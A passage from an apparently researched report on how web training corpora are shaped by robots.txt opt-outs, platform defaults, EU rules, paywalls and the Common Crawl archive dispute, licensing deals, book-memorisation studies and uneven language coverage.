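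Domains whose robots.txt files restrict AI crawlers supplied about 1% of the tokens in mid-2023 and 5–7% in April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. The increase came directly after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended. It was largest among news sites, which had nearly 45% of their tokens in the large-domain sample restricted by 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. By number of sites, 26.5% of each corpus's top 2,000 domains had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen domains.

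Sites blocked some companies' crawlers more than others. In C4's largest domains, they fully blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the tokens and Meta's from 4.1%. Each company that obeys robots.txt therefore has its own sampling frame, and OpenAI, the best-known company, has the smallest. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many site owners do not know every crawler's name or cannot keep their lists current.

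About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms of service restrict crawling or AI use. This group overlaps with the sites that block crawlers through robots.txt, but is much larger. Most crawlers do not act on terms written in ordinary prose. C4 dates from 2019 and still contains the text from all these sites, so these figures measure what a builder would lose by applying the sites' 2024 restrictions.

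### Popular sites and news outlets

In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched robots.txt from the million websites that Chrome users visit most. Of these sites, 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, 9.5% CCBot, 9.1% ClaudeBot and 8.9% Google-Extended. Only 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. Only 4.0% of shopping sites blocked it, compared with over 14% of both news and entertainment sites.

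They then examined 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades outlets for political slant and accuracy. Of the outlets rated high for factual accuracy, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, while only 8.4% of outlets with a mixed rating and 3.7% of outlets with a low one did so. Among politically neutral outlets, 58.0% blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

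The difference between left and right depends on the measure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also placed about 15,200 domains politically by how often registered Democrats and Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. Among domains with a lopsided audience, 7.3% on the left and 7.0% on the right blocked GPTBot, compared with 18.5% of balanced ones. Domains in the middle have the highest blocking rate on both measures, but only the ratings put the right below the left. The gap between balanced and lopsided domains is new. In September 2022, the two groups blocked CCBot at nearly equal rates of 2.6% and 3.0%.

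*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared robots.txt rules for 63 AI crawlers at 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. Among sites with a valid robots.txt, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones fully blocked at least one AI crawler. Misinformation sites more often have no robots.txt, and across all working sites the shares are about 58% and 7%. Archived copies show such blocking rising among reputable sites from 23% in September 2023 to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025, while among misinformation sites it rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

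Reputable publishers evidently monitor their robots.txt files. In July 2024, a month after news outlets reported that the AI search company Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 sites that had given its crawler partial access blocked it completely.

The contrast is weaker in how servers respond to crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage under the name ClaudeBot and compared the response with the one their own crawler received. About 25% of the reputable sites and 26% of the misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot. Hardly any of the misinformation sites that did so had a matching rule in robots.txt. Between these blocks and the written rules, a ClaudeBot that obeyed robots.txt would miss at least 42% of the reputable sites and probably under 30% of the misinformation sites, a much smaller gap than 60% to 9%.

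Both studies took their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Media Bias/Fact Check also mostly rates English-language outlets. In addition, a site may refuse one company's crawlers but admit another's. *The Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, for example, admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements and refuse others.

### Opt-outs that a platform sets

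These audits all treat a site's robots.txt file as its owner's decision. Lawenda, whose Slovak sample showed how refusing sites disappear from Common Crawl's lists, also investigated who wrote the files. In October 2026 he crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on those lists and reached 3,445,751 sites. Only 1.3% opted out of AI training, with national rates from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. He then compared the files with the templates of known website platforms and searched for byte-identical files.

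Platform and hosting defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15–20% in the other three countries. Nearly all of the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet, which hosts online shops. Shoptet adds a line to each shop's robots.txt that allows search but not AI training, unless the shopkeeper changes the setting. The line uses Content Signals, a format Cloudflare introduced in 2025 for stating what a crawler may do with a page after fetching it. The line appeared between August and September 2026 on 23 of the 25 shops that Lawenda traced through archived copies. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would drop to 0.84% and the Slovak rate would drop from 2.94% to 0.88%.

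| Setting | Starts switched on? | Vendor's sites that carry the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish shops | Yes | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops | Yes | 60–67% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | No | 0.3–2.1% |
| Squarespace's AI setting | No | 0.2% |

In a statistical model, platforms accounted for 90% of the difference between the Czech and German rates and 84% of the difference between the Slovak and German rates. The model shows an association, and five countries are too few to isolate the effect of national law. Still, a researcher looking only at the national rates might conclude that Czechs object to AI training more than Germans do.

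The results also depend on the sampling frame. In the random sample from the Slovak registry, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on Common Crawl's list, so the list understates the opt-out rate by about a third. Defaults accounted for only 30% of the opt-outs in the random sample. Shoptet's default line does not block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, so its shops remain on the list. Cloudflare's managed file does block CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used this file were missing from the list. Common Crawl's list therefore overrepresents opt-outs that owners did not choose, because it omits many of those they did.

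Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that an intermediary sets for its users. Polish shopkeepers are unlikely to be hundreds of times more opposed to AI training than Squarespace's customers. Most people in both groups appear to have kept the setting they were given, so neither opt-out rate measures what they want. Whether an individual Shoptet shop or Squarespace site opts out is therefore weak evidence of its owner's view.

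The default is still defensible, because few shopkeepers have time to learn crawler names, they can change the setting, and people delegate plenty of other decisions to the firms that run their websites. But an owner who doesn't know about the setting hasn't delegated the decision, and may lose visibility in AI products as a result. Lawenda's alternatives are to disclose the default, ask each owner when a site opens, or leave the setting off. Of these, asking gives the best evidence of what an owner wants. Cloudflare has asked new customers since July 2025 whether to block AI crawlers.

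Survey organisations face a similar problem when the manager of a block of flats turns an interviewer away. The residents are recorded as nonrespondents although nobody has asked them. The interviewer has no right to enter without permission, but can write to the residents. A corpus builder who respects Shoptet's signal could likewise contact the shopkeepers to find out how many of them would themselves refuse.

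### Rules and network blocks in late 2026

Whether a default counts as a refusal is also a legal question in the European Union. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use, which can be done for online content with a machine-readable signal. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. The reservation is meant to come from the rightholder, but as Lawenda notes, a site's owner often does not hold the rights to its content.

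No common standard defines a valid reservation. German law requires a reservation to be machine-readable, while the Slovak statute does not specify a form. A Dutch court found that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient, and a Hungarian court accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. German courts have disagreed over whether a sentence in ordinary language is enough. As of October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had not yet ruled on this question, and the EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled on whether the mining exception covers training language models.

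*Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons' submission to a European Commission consultation, complains that AI companies do not respect the existing tools and proposes a standard with an EU registry of opt-outs. The registry would give researchers something close to a list of refusals, including those from sites no crawler had visited. In *Copyright & AI*, written for an industry advocacy site, Wham (2026) argues that mandatory mechanisms could be ineffective and costly, and prefers international standards.

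Data protection law may also push AI developers to exclude more sites. In draft guidance, the European Data Protection Board tells them to avoid sites that block scraping through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). The Board also suggests skipping sites for minors, which would protect children but leave less of their writing in the corpus.

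In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a new training opt-out, which an Anthropic employee had proposed at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main internet standards body. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, places the announcement within years of dispute between publishers and the companies that crawl their sites. A general signal about training would let site owners opt out without listing each crawler by name, a change that Longpre and colleagues had called for in 2024. The signal would still only express a preference, which a crawler's operator could ignore.

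A robots.txt rule is only a request, so site owners who want to enforce it can have a network company block the crawler. Cloudflare, for example, handles traffic for many websites and can withhold pages from crawlers it recognises. These blocks don't appear in robots.txt, so audits of the files undercount refusals by an unknown amount. Some sites also use robots.txt to explicitly allow AI crawlers. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a protocol with consent and payment built in, Cloudflare's data show that GPTBot is the AI crawler sites most often disallow by name and also the one they most often allow.

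Small sites fear that refusing AI training will also make them lose search visibility, so their owners find it harder to decide on the two separately than it is in principle. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that the European Commission has asked publishers whether Google's opt-out from AI search is adequate, with answers due by 28 August 2026.

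### Sites, tokens and viewpoints

Shoptet's setting more than quadrupled the Czech opt-out rate, but it covers shops, whose text is mostly about products. A large discussion forum that blocks the same crawlers counts as one site, but its block removes the writing of thousands of people who had no part in the decision. The share of sites that opt out is therefore a poor measure of how much text a corpus loses, and even an accurate count of the lost text would be a poor guide to whose views are missing.

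The clearest figures on how many tokens these opt-outs remove come from Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, ranked domains by the amount of text they supplied and checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the top million English and top million non-English domains. If a site blocked any of the main AI training crawlers, they removed its text from every crawl back to 2013. If they could not retrieve a site's file, they kept its text. This filtering removed about 8% of the English tokens, from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion, and about 4% of the multilingual tokens, from 47 to 45 trillion.

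Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not explain why the English loss was larger. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the English corpus, FineWeb-Edu, had already been filtered for educational text and the multilingual one had not. That filter may well explain part of the difference. Fan and colleagues examined the same English corpus and found that the domains with the largest losses were mainly publishers of news, science and health information. The non-English check also spread a million domains over more than 1,800 languages, so it may have missed more of the text. Within the multilingual corpus, the losses were mostly in the major European languages.

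A different sample of FineWeb-Edu gives a much higher figure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took pages only from the million most visited sites, and over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains had closed to CCBot by August 2025. But they found no decline in educational quality in newer crawls. The share of text that passed the educational filter rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

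We can illustrate how refusals could affect the mix of viewpoints with 300 hypothetical news outlets, 100 of each political position, that publish equal amounts of text. We remove those that block GPTBot, at the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found.

| Position | Outlets before | Outlets after | Share of remaining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100 | 42 | 19% |
| Left-leaning | 100 | 80 | 37% |
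| Right-leaning | 100 | 96 | 44% |

In this example, neutral outlets fall from a third of the text to a fifth, although 73% of all outlets remain. The change in real corpora is less clear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger English corpus that FineWeb-Edu comes from. The share of tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from strongly partisan sources rose from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left.

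These percentages need caution. Elsewhere in the same paper, strongly partisan domains on both sides together make up 27.7% of tokens in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025, less than the sum of the two separate figures. The discussion gives much larger relative increases, but divides the years differently. The partisan share grew in every version, though by different amounts, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the growth. Partisan sites may have published more, or Common Crawl may have picked different pages.

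Views can also remain in a corpus after the site that published them opts out. After removing the opted-out domains, Fan and colleagues searched the remaining text for 50-token passages that matched articles from *The New York Times*. The share of documents with such a match fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the articles. They suggest that these copies help explain why removing news had so little effect on the models they trained. Material that is already prominent is more likely to be reprinted, so a local paper's report on a planning dispute is less likely to remain in the corpus this way.

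Bouchaud and Ramaciotti propose that corpus builders adjust their sampling to the known pattern of refusals. With 42 of 100 neutral outlets still open to crawlers, a builder could restore the group's original share by counting each one about 2.4 times. But the outlets that remain probably differ from those that left. The most visited sites are the most likely to block crawlers, so the extra weight would go to smaller publications.

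## Paywalls, logins and licensed text

A robots.txt file is a request that crawlers stay away, whereas a paywall or login is meant to block anyone who has not paid or joined. But many paywalls stop human readers and not crawlers. Text behind a paywall can also reach a corpus through a licence, a reprint or a pirated copy, so a paywall on an article is weak evidence that a model never trained on it.

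### Four barriers

When someone opens a news article, the publisher's server sends their browser a file that contains text and usually some JavaScript code. With a soft paywall, the file holds the whole article, and the browser runs code that hides the text if the reader has no subscription. Google's *Fix Search-related JavaScript problems*, a guide for website owners, warns that this "isn't a reliable way to limit access to the content". Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, saves the file without running the code, so it keeps the full article.

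A server with a hard paywall checks for a subscription before sending the article. CCBot has no subscription, so it gets at most a headline and a few opening lines. Logins similarly block it from private groups and messaging services, although an outsider usually needs an invitation to these rather than a subscription. Some text has no web address, such as the minutes a village council keeps on paper.

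| Barrier | What CCBot receives | Main writing lost | Other routes into a corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft paywall | The whole article, unless robots.txt forbids it | Little | Licences, reprints |
| Hard paywall | A headline or summary | Specialist news, trade newsletters, scholarly journals | Licences, free drafts, piracy |
| Login | A sign-in page | Conversation in private groups and messages | The platform's owner, leaks |
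| Never online | Nothing | Speech, letters, paper records | Scanning, transcription |

Greg Lindahl confirmed much of this for Common Crawl in a mailing-list thread, *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions* (Nayak, 2025). CCBot never tries to log in or sends cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor. It also ignores JavaScript, so if a site uses JavaScript to hide its text and does not block CCBot in robots.txt, the crawler "will have no idea that there is a paywall". When a site uses JavaScript to load its articles, CCBot saves a nearly empty page.

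Paywalls may also reduce coverage indirectly. *Keeping out the Masses* (Papadopoulos, Athanasakis and colleagues, 2019) found that paywalls were generally trivial to get around, but that sites with paywalls attracted fewer incoming links. Common Crawl uses links to decide how many pages to fetch from a domain, so a soft paywall could shrink a newspaper's share of the archive even though CCBot can read every article.

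### The dispute over Common Crawl's archive

On 4 November 2025 *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Alex Reisner, who had searched Common Crawl's archive for normally paywalled journalism. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, he found millions of articles from publications including *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Atlantic* itself.

Reisner also investigated what happened when publishers asked Common Crawl to remove their work. *The New York Times* asked in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, asked a year later. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the Alliance that about 50% of its members' content was gone from the archive, and other publishers heard figures of 50, 70 and then 80%. Reisner still found large quantities of these publishers' articles, and found no sign in the file dates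 that anyone had altered an archive file since 2016. The search tool on Common Crawl's website reported "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles. The tool gave the same false result in several crawls for more than 1,000 other domains, most of them publishers'.

Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight*, denying that CCBot goes behind paywalls or that Common Crawl lied to publishers. He says that nobody can edit the archive's files without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves its pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its public search tools and indexes. He says a "no captures" result reflects how Common Crawl generates the index, not what it stores.

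The two accounts largely agree that the old articles are still in the archive and that the search tool does not show them. They disagree about what to call this. Skrenta's statement that "We do not scrape paywalled material" can only be right if soft paywalls do not count, because Lindahl had explained six months earlier that the crawler cannot detect them. The percentages are harder to defend, because a publisher told that half its content is gone from the archive will assume that people can no longer download that half, and because Skrenta did not tell Reisner where the figures came from.

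Outsiders can check much of this. Anyone can download Common Crawl's archive files, read their dates and search them for an article, although an article behind a paywall today may have been free when CCBot fetched it. Since September 2025, Common Crawl has also published a registry of every legal opt-out request it has received. Outsiders can see its private correspondence only if a recipient releases it.

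Because of the false search results, a researcher auditing coverage may look up a newspaper in the search tool and record it as missing, even though corpus builders who download the files still get its articles. The *Infini-News* paper (2026) states that its collection of 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive "inherently lacks paywalled content from premium outlets". That is a reasonable assumption about hard paywalls, but the collection may well include soft-paywalled articles.

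On 29 April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, sent Common Crawl formal demands on behalf of a group of publishers. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that the group included CNN, NBC and USA Today. According to the Alliance's announcement, *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, it wants Common Crawl to delete articles on request, forbid AI uses in its terms and warn users of the archive about publishers' opt-outs. PPC Land (2026) reported that some members had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier, without result.

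The Alliance also objects to Common Crawl's funding. It calculates from public tax filings that donors close to AI companies or data brokers gave over 60% of donations in 2024. Skrenta, however, describes AI companies' donations as a small fraction of operating needs.

In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. The group argues that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", meaning that Common Crawl should need permission before it copies anything (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Its lawyers are also examining whether Common Crawl misled publishers about removals. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

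Both groups want Common Crawl to delete old articles as well as stop collecting new ones, because blocking CCBot doesn't remove the archived copies. If Common Crawl deleted those copies, developers starting a new corpus would lose access to them, but companies that had already downloaded the archive could keep theirs.

### Testing whether a model knows a book

AI companies rarely disclose what they train on, so researchers use tests called membership inference to look for signs that a finished model was trained on a particular text. Ideally, a researcher would compare the model with an identical one trained without the text, but training a second model of that size costs far too much. Researchers instead compare texts that could have been in the training data with texts that probably could not.

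In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) used this approach on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that puts part of each book online free and keeps the rest behind a paywall. For each passage, they had another model write three paraphrases, then asked an OpenAI model which of the four versions was the original. They repeated the question with the options in all 24 possible orders, because models tend to pick options in certain positions.

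GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, picked the original 78% of the time even for books published after its training data ended, compared with 25% for guessing. Capable models are good at telling human prose from a paraphrase, so a high score alone does not show that a model has seen a book. Rosenblat and colleagues therefore compared older books with newer ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

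GPT-4o's AUROC on paywalled text was 0.82. With 19 older and 5 newer books, this means an older book scored higher than a newer one in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs. Because there were so few books, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Two smaller or older models, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, had AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.54, close to chance.

A test like this can mislead because older books differ from newer ones in subject and style, and a model may do better on the older ones without having trained on them. Rosenblat and colleagues checked for this by assuming an earlier training cutoff, which separated the two groups of books less well than the true cutoff. Two of the five "unseen" books had been partly available as drafts before the cutoff, so the model may have trained on parts of them, which would make the real difference larger than the measured one. A null result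 is also ambiguous, because GPT-4o Mini may have trained on the same books and memorized less of them.

Even a correct positive result does not show how the text entered the training data. All the books were in LibGen, a large pirate library, but passages could also have come from quotations on other sites or from users who pasted them into a chatbot. The study also does not show that GPT-4o recognized paywalled text better than free text. Its overall scores were higher on paywalled text, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared passages on either side of the point where the free preview ends. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three researchers, runs the books' publisher, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work.

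Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, studied a much larger set of 12,916 books. About half were in Books3, a collection of some 196,000 pirated books that Shawn Presser compiled for training language models. They took about 100 short passages from each book, hid a name in each passage and asked models to supply it. The passages contain few clues for a reader who does not know the book, and people score 0% on similar tests.

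Popular books are more likely to be pirated and to be quoted elsewhere, so simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading. Jia and Nagaraj used publication dates instead. Books3 has an unusual surplus of titles from the early 2010s, perhaps because the pirate library it came from was most active then. If a book's publication year affects a model's score only through the book's chance of being in Books3, then differences in scores between years can be used to estimate the effect of inclusion.

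On this estimate, being in Books3 raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points (23% of its average score) and GPT-4o's by 2.3 points (21%). The gains were 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and a large version of Meta's Llama, while a small Llama model showed no effect. But the assumption about years could fail. Other pirate collections may have a similar surplus, in which case the estimate reflects piracy in general. Books from the 2020s also had less time to collect reviews and quotations before the models' training data ended.

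The legal scholar Matthew Sag objects to the paper's claim that pirated books improve "performance". In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, he argues that filling in names measures memorisation and is almost no evidence of whether a model summarises or reasons well. He is right, but memorisation is the kind of evidence someone needs to find out what a corpus contained.

Models often memorize little of a book they were trained on. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) recovered about 5.5% of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 but only 1.2% from the 8-billion version. Tests for memorized text can therefore miss a book that was in a small model's corpus.

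The effect of Books3 was larger for less popular books. A model can pick up much of a famous book from reviews and quotations, but an obscure book has fewer substitutes, so more depends on whether the corpus includes the book itself. Skrenta's remark to Reisner about the loss of any one publisher, that "whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites," therefore applies better to famous books than to obscure ones.

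### Whose writing each barrier removes

Soft paywalls by themselves remove little subscription journalism. The larger losses come from robots.txt rules, which news outlets use far more than other sites, and from hard paywalls. A hard paywall removes the work of a fairly small number of professional writers, but those writers also record what other people say. For example, without a court reporter's article, the corpus may have no account of what a tenant told the judge.

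A corpus without subscription journals can still include drafts that researchers post for free, so scholarly fields where this is customary lose less than fields that publish mainly in books. Pirated books fill some of the gap, but they cover some publishers and periods more than others. Jia and Nagaraj report that Books3 held over 30,000 titles from Penguin Random House and its imprints but 1,800 from Oxford University Press, and that almost 80% of its books dated from 2000 to 2019.

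Logins exclude a different group of people. Someone who gives advice every day in a closed group for carers may write more than a newspaper columnist and still contribute nothing to a web corpus. Logins also hide some of what published authors think. A doctor may write cautiously about a hospital on a public blog, for example, and complain about it in a private forum. Many members of such groups talk freely because they expect outsiders not to read their posts, which is a good reason to leave those posts out of the corpus.

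### Who gets a licence

AI companies can pay for text that their crawlers cannot reach or are not allowed to collect. Nobody has a full list of these agreements. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) puts the number at about 280 in April 2026, while Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts 91 public ones, 24 of them OpenAI's. A former Meta dealmaker quoted in the second source guesses that there are 50 to 100 unannounced deals for every public one.

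The known deals favour large rightsholders. The table combines terms from *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), Jia and Nagaraj, and the journalism magazine CJR.

| Text | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp newspapers, including *The Wall Street Journal* | OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years |
| Reddit discussions | Google | About $60 million a year |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
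| Taylor & Francis journals and textbooks | Microsoft | About $10 million |

The same newspaper can therefore be in one company's data and missing from another's. *The New York Times* licenses its work to Amazon and is suing OpenAI. A developer with neither a licence nor an old copy of the archive would have to rely on reprints of *Times* articles, which Fan and colleagues found to be common.

A licensing deal does not always add text to pretraining data. *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that publishers typically let the buyer train on their work, often including paywalled articles. But under the news site Axios's agreement with OpenAI, as Digiday describes it, ChatGPT uses Axios articles to answer questions and links to them. A model can look up an article for one answer without having been trained on it.

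There is little evidence on languages. Most of the partners these sources name publish in English, though a few, such as *Le Monde* in France and Axel Springer in Germany, publish in other large European languages. An interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options* says OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, while Google signs a handful more. If so, a country's licensed journalism may come mainly from one company, and a minority-language paper would rarely be the first choice.

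Some deals with AI firms involve local news. Meta's agreement with USA Today Co. covers new and archival material from a network of 200 local publications, according to Digiday, and OpenAI has paid for Axios to open local newsrooms in cities such as Pittsburgh and Boulder. Both deals go through a large company. An interviewee in The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* sees little evidence that industry-wide deals bring smaller publishers meaningful revenue. She also argues that AI firms want material that the open web lacks, including council minutes and regional languages, which would give local papers something to sell.

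Some local papers are also closing another route into training data. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that more than 340 American local news sites now limit the Internet Archive's access to their stories. Major publishers had already done the same for fear that AI companies would scrape the archive's copies. Many of the local sites belong to five of the country's largest local newspaper owners, including USA Today Co., so some stories may be available to Meta but not to an open archive.

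## Language and dialect: corpus counts compared with speakers

Crawlers miss online text that is behind paywalls or logins, or on sites that refuse them. Two billion people do not use the internet at all. Among languages used online, some have hundreds of times more crawled pages per speaker than others, although the software that counts pages by language is least accurate for the rarest languages.

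### Who is offline

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Rural people are about twice as likely to be offline as city people (37% against 18%). The gap between the sexes is smaller, with 79% of men and 74% of women online. Among people aged 15 to 24, 86% are online, compared with 74% of everyone else.

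The coverage formula gives a rough estimate of how this biases measured opinion. If the 24% of people who are offline hold some view 20 points less often than people online, a perfect survey of everyone online would overstate its support by about 5 points. A web corpus leaves out at least 24% of people, because many who are online never write in public. Online access can also be limited. The average mobile broadband subscription uses 3.4 GB a month in low-income countries, compared with 20 GB in high-income ones.

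### Pages per speaker

Poor and rural places are also where people speak many of the world's smaller languages, so we would expect those languages to be scarce in a crawl. Common Crawl uses a program called Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2) to label the language of each HTML page, and publishes each language's share of pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, lists the shares of the smaller languages in the August 2026 crawl. Common Crawl put its June crawl at 2.10 billion pages, and multiplying a share by that total gives an approximate page count.

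For English and German, the table uses two outside estimates as a range. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts English at 20% of web pages, and W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. Neither measures Common Crawl, but the comparison does not depend on which is closer to Common Crawl's share. The speaker numbers are rounded reference figures.

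| Language | Native speakers | Share of pages | Pages | Pages per native speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 390 million | 20–50% | 420 million to 1 billion | 1.1–2.7 |
| German | 90 million | 2–6% | 45–124 million | 0.5–1.4 |
| Gujarati | 65.5 million | 0.0127% | 267,000 | 0.004 |
| Amharic | 35 million | 0.0046% | 97,000 | 0.003 |
| Kashmiri | 7 million | Rounds to 0.0000% | Under 1,100 | Under 0.0002 |

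Gujarati has about one page for every 250 speakers, and even the lowest figure for English is more than 250 times that. Gujarati speakers make up about 0.8% of the world's population, roughly sixty times their language's share of the crawl. Kashmiri is mainly a spoken language, and schools in Kashmir teach mostly in Urdu and English, so many Kashmiri speakers rarely write it. A better crawler would find little more Kashmiri text, so the remaining options are recordings and fieldwork.

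The shares also reflect how Common Crawl picks its pages. Common Crawl has acknowledged that English is overrepresented, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to submit URLs for it to crawl. The amount of text it is missing is hard to estimate because measurements of the web conflict. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts Hindi at under 0.1% of websites, while OBDILCI puts it at 3.8% of pages. The two projects count different things, but a corpus builder using one would reach a very different conclusion from a builder using the other about whether a crawl had missed most of the Hindi web.

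Counting tokens instead of pages would change the numbers again. Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, are trained mainly on English and split a Gujarati sentence into more tokens than its English translation, so token counts tend to overstate Gujarati's share of the text.

### People who write in a second language

All these ratios divide by native speakers, but people who learned English at school write a large part of the English web. About 1.5 billion people speak English to some degree, and dividing by all of them lowers the English figure to between 0.3 and 0.7 pages per speaker. Published comparisons sometimes mix native and second-language speakers. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization*, which plots speakers against words of training text, warns that one of its sources tends to count native speakers while the other often includes second-language speakers.

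If a Gujarati-speaking pharmacist blogs in English, the posts add a Gujarati speaker's views to the corpus but count only toward English. The ratio of a language's corpus count to its number of speakers therefore measures how scarce the language is in the corpus, and it can exaggerate how scarce its speakers' views are.

Gujarati speakers who write in English are probably richer, more urban and better educated than those who do not, so their English pages are a skewed sample of the group and do not make up for the missing Gujarati ones. Giving these pages extra weight would not correct the skew, as with the rural people online in the earlier example. Some subjects may also come up only in Gujarati, such as a dispute between neighbouring villages that nobody has a reason to describe to foreigners.

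### Why software miscounts rare languages

CLD2 can recognise 160 languages, while people speak about 7,000. A page in any other language gets the wrong label or none. CLD2 reports up to three languages for a page, but Common Crawl's published language shares count only the first. If an Amharic speaker comments at length under an English article, the whole page counts as English.

Rare languages also suffer from simple arithmetic. Let $\pi$ be the share of pages that are really in a language, $r$ the fraction of those that the software finds, and $f$ the fraction of all other pages that it wrongly gives the same label. The share of labelled pages that are correct is then

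$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a crawl of 2.1 billion pages contains 10,000 in a small language. A detector that finds 90% of them, and wrongly assigns only one in 100,000 of the other pages to that language, returns 9,000 correct pages and 21,000 wrong ones. The same error rates would hardly matter for English.

Gujarati is easier to detect because few pages in other languages use a similar script. Kashmiri is usually written in a script close to Urdu's, so the detector may well count some Kashmiri pages as Urdu. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) tested language identification on web text in 109 languages, using more than 350,000 lines that volunteers from language communities helped to label. It found that current models still perform poorly on underrepresented languages.

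A builder can get cleaner data by keeping only the pages whose language the software identifies with high confidence. This tends to discard pages that mix languages, and many bilingual people mix languages whenever they write informally. It can also remove English from places where English looks different, including parts of Asia.

### Pages that no speaker wrote

A page can be in a language without having been written by anyone who speaks it. If a site machine-translates 5,000 articles into 100 languages, the added pages are a negligible share of the hundreds of millions in English, but they make up 83% of the pages in a language that previously had 1,000 genuine ones.

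In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) divided two large open corpora into groups by language and country, such as Arabic from Egypt. Of the 5,954 groups with enough text to study, 34% had more than half of their documents from a single domain. In 83 groups, every document came from one domain, typically a multilingual portal or a "content farm" of machine-translated pages.

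These figures measure concentration, which is an imperfect sign of machine translation. A dominant domain may be a real newspaper, and several machine-translated sites can together supply most of a small language's text without any one dominating.

A model may learn some grammar and vocabulary from machine translations, but they are almost no use for learning the viewpoints of a language's speakers, because a translated page contains the opinions of whoever wrote the original. Like other overcoverage, machine translations make a language look better covered than it is.

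### FineWeb-CLaR and the missing Caribbean

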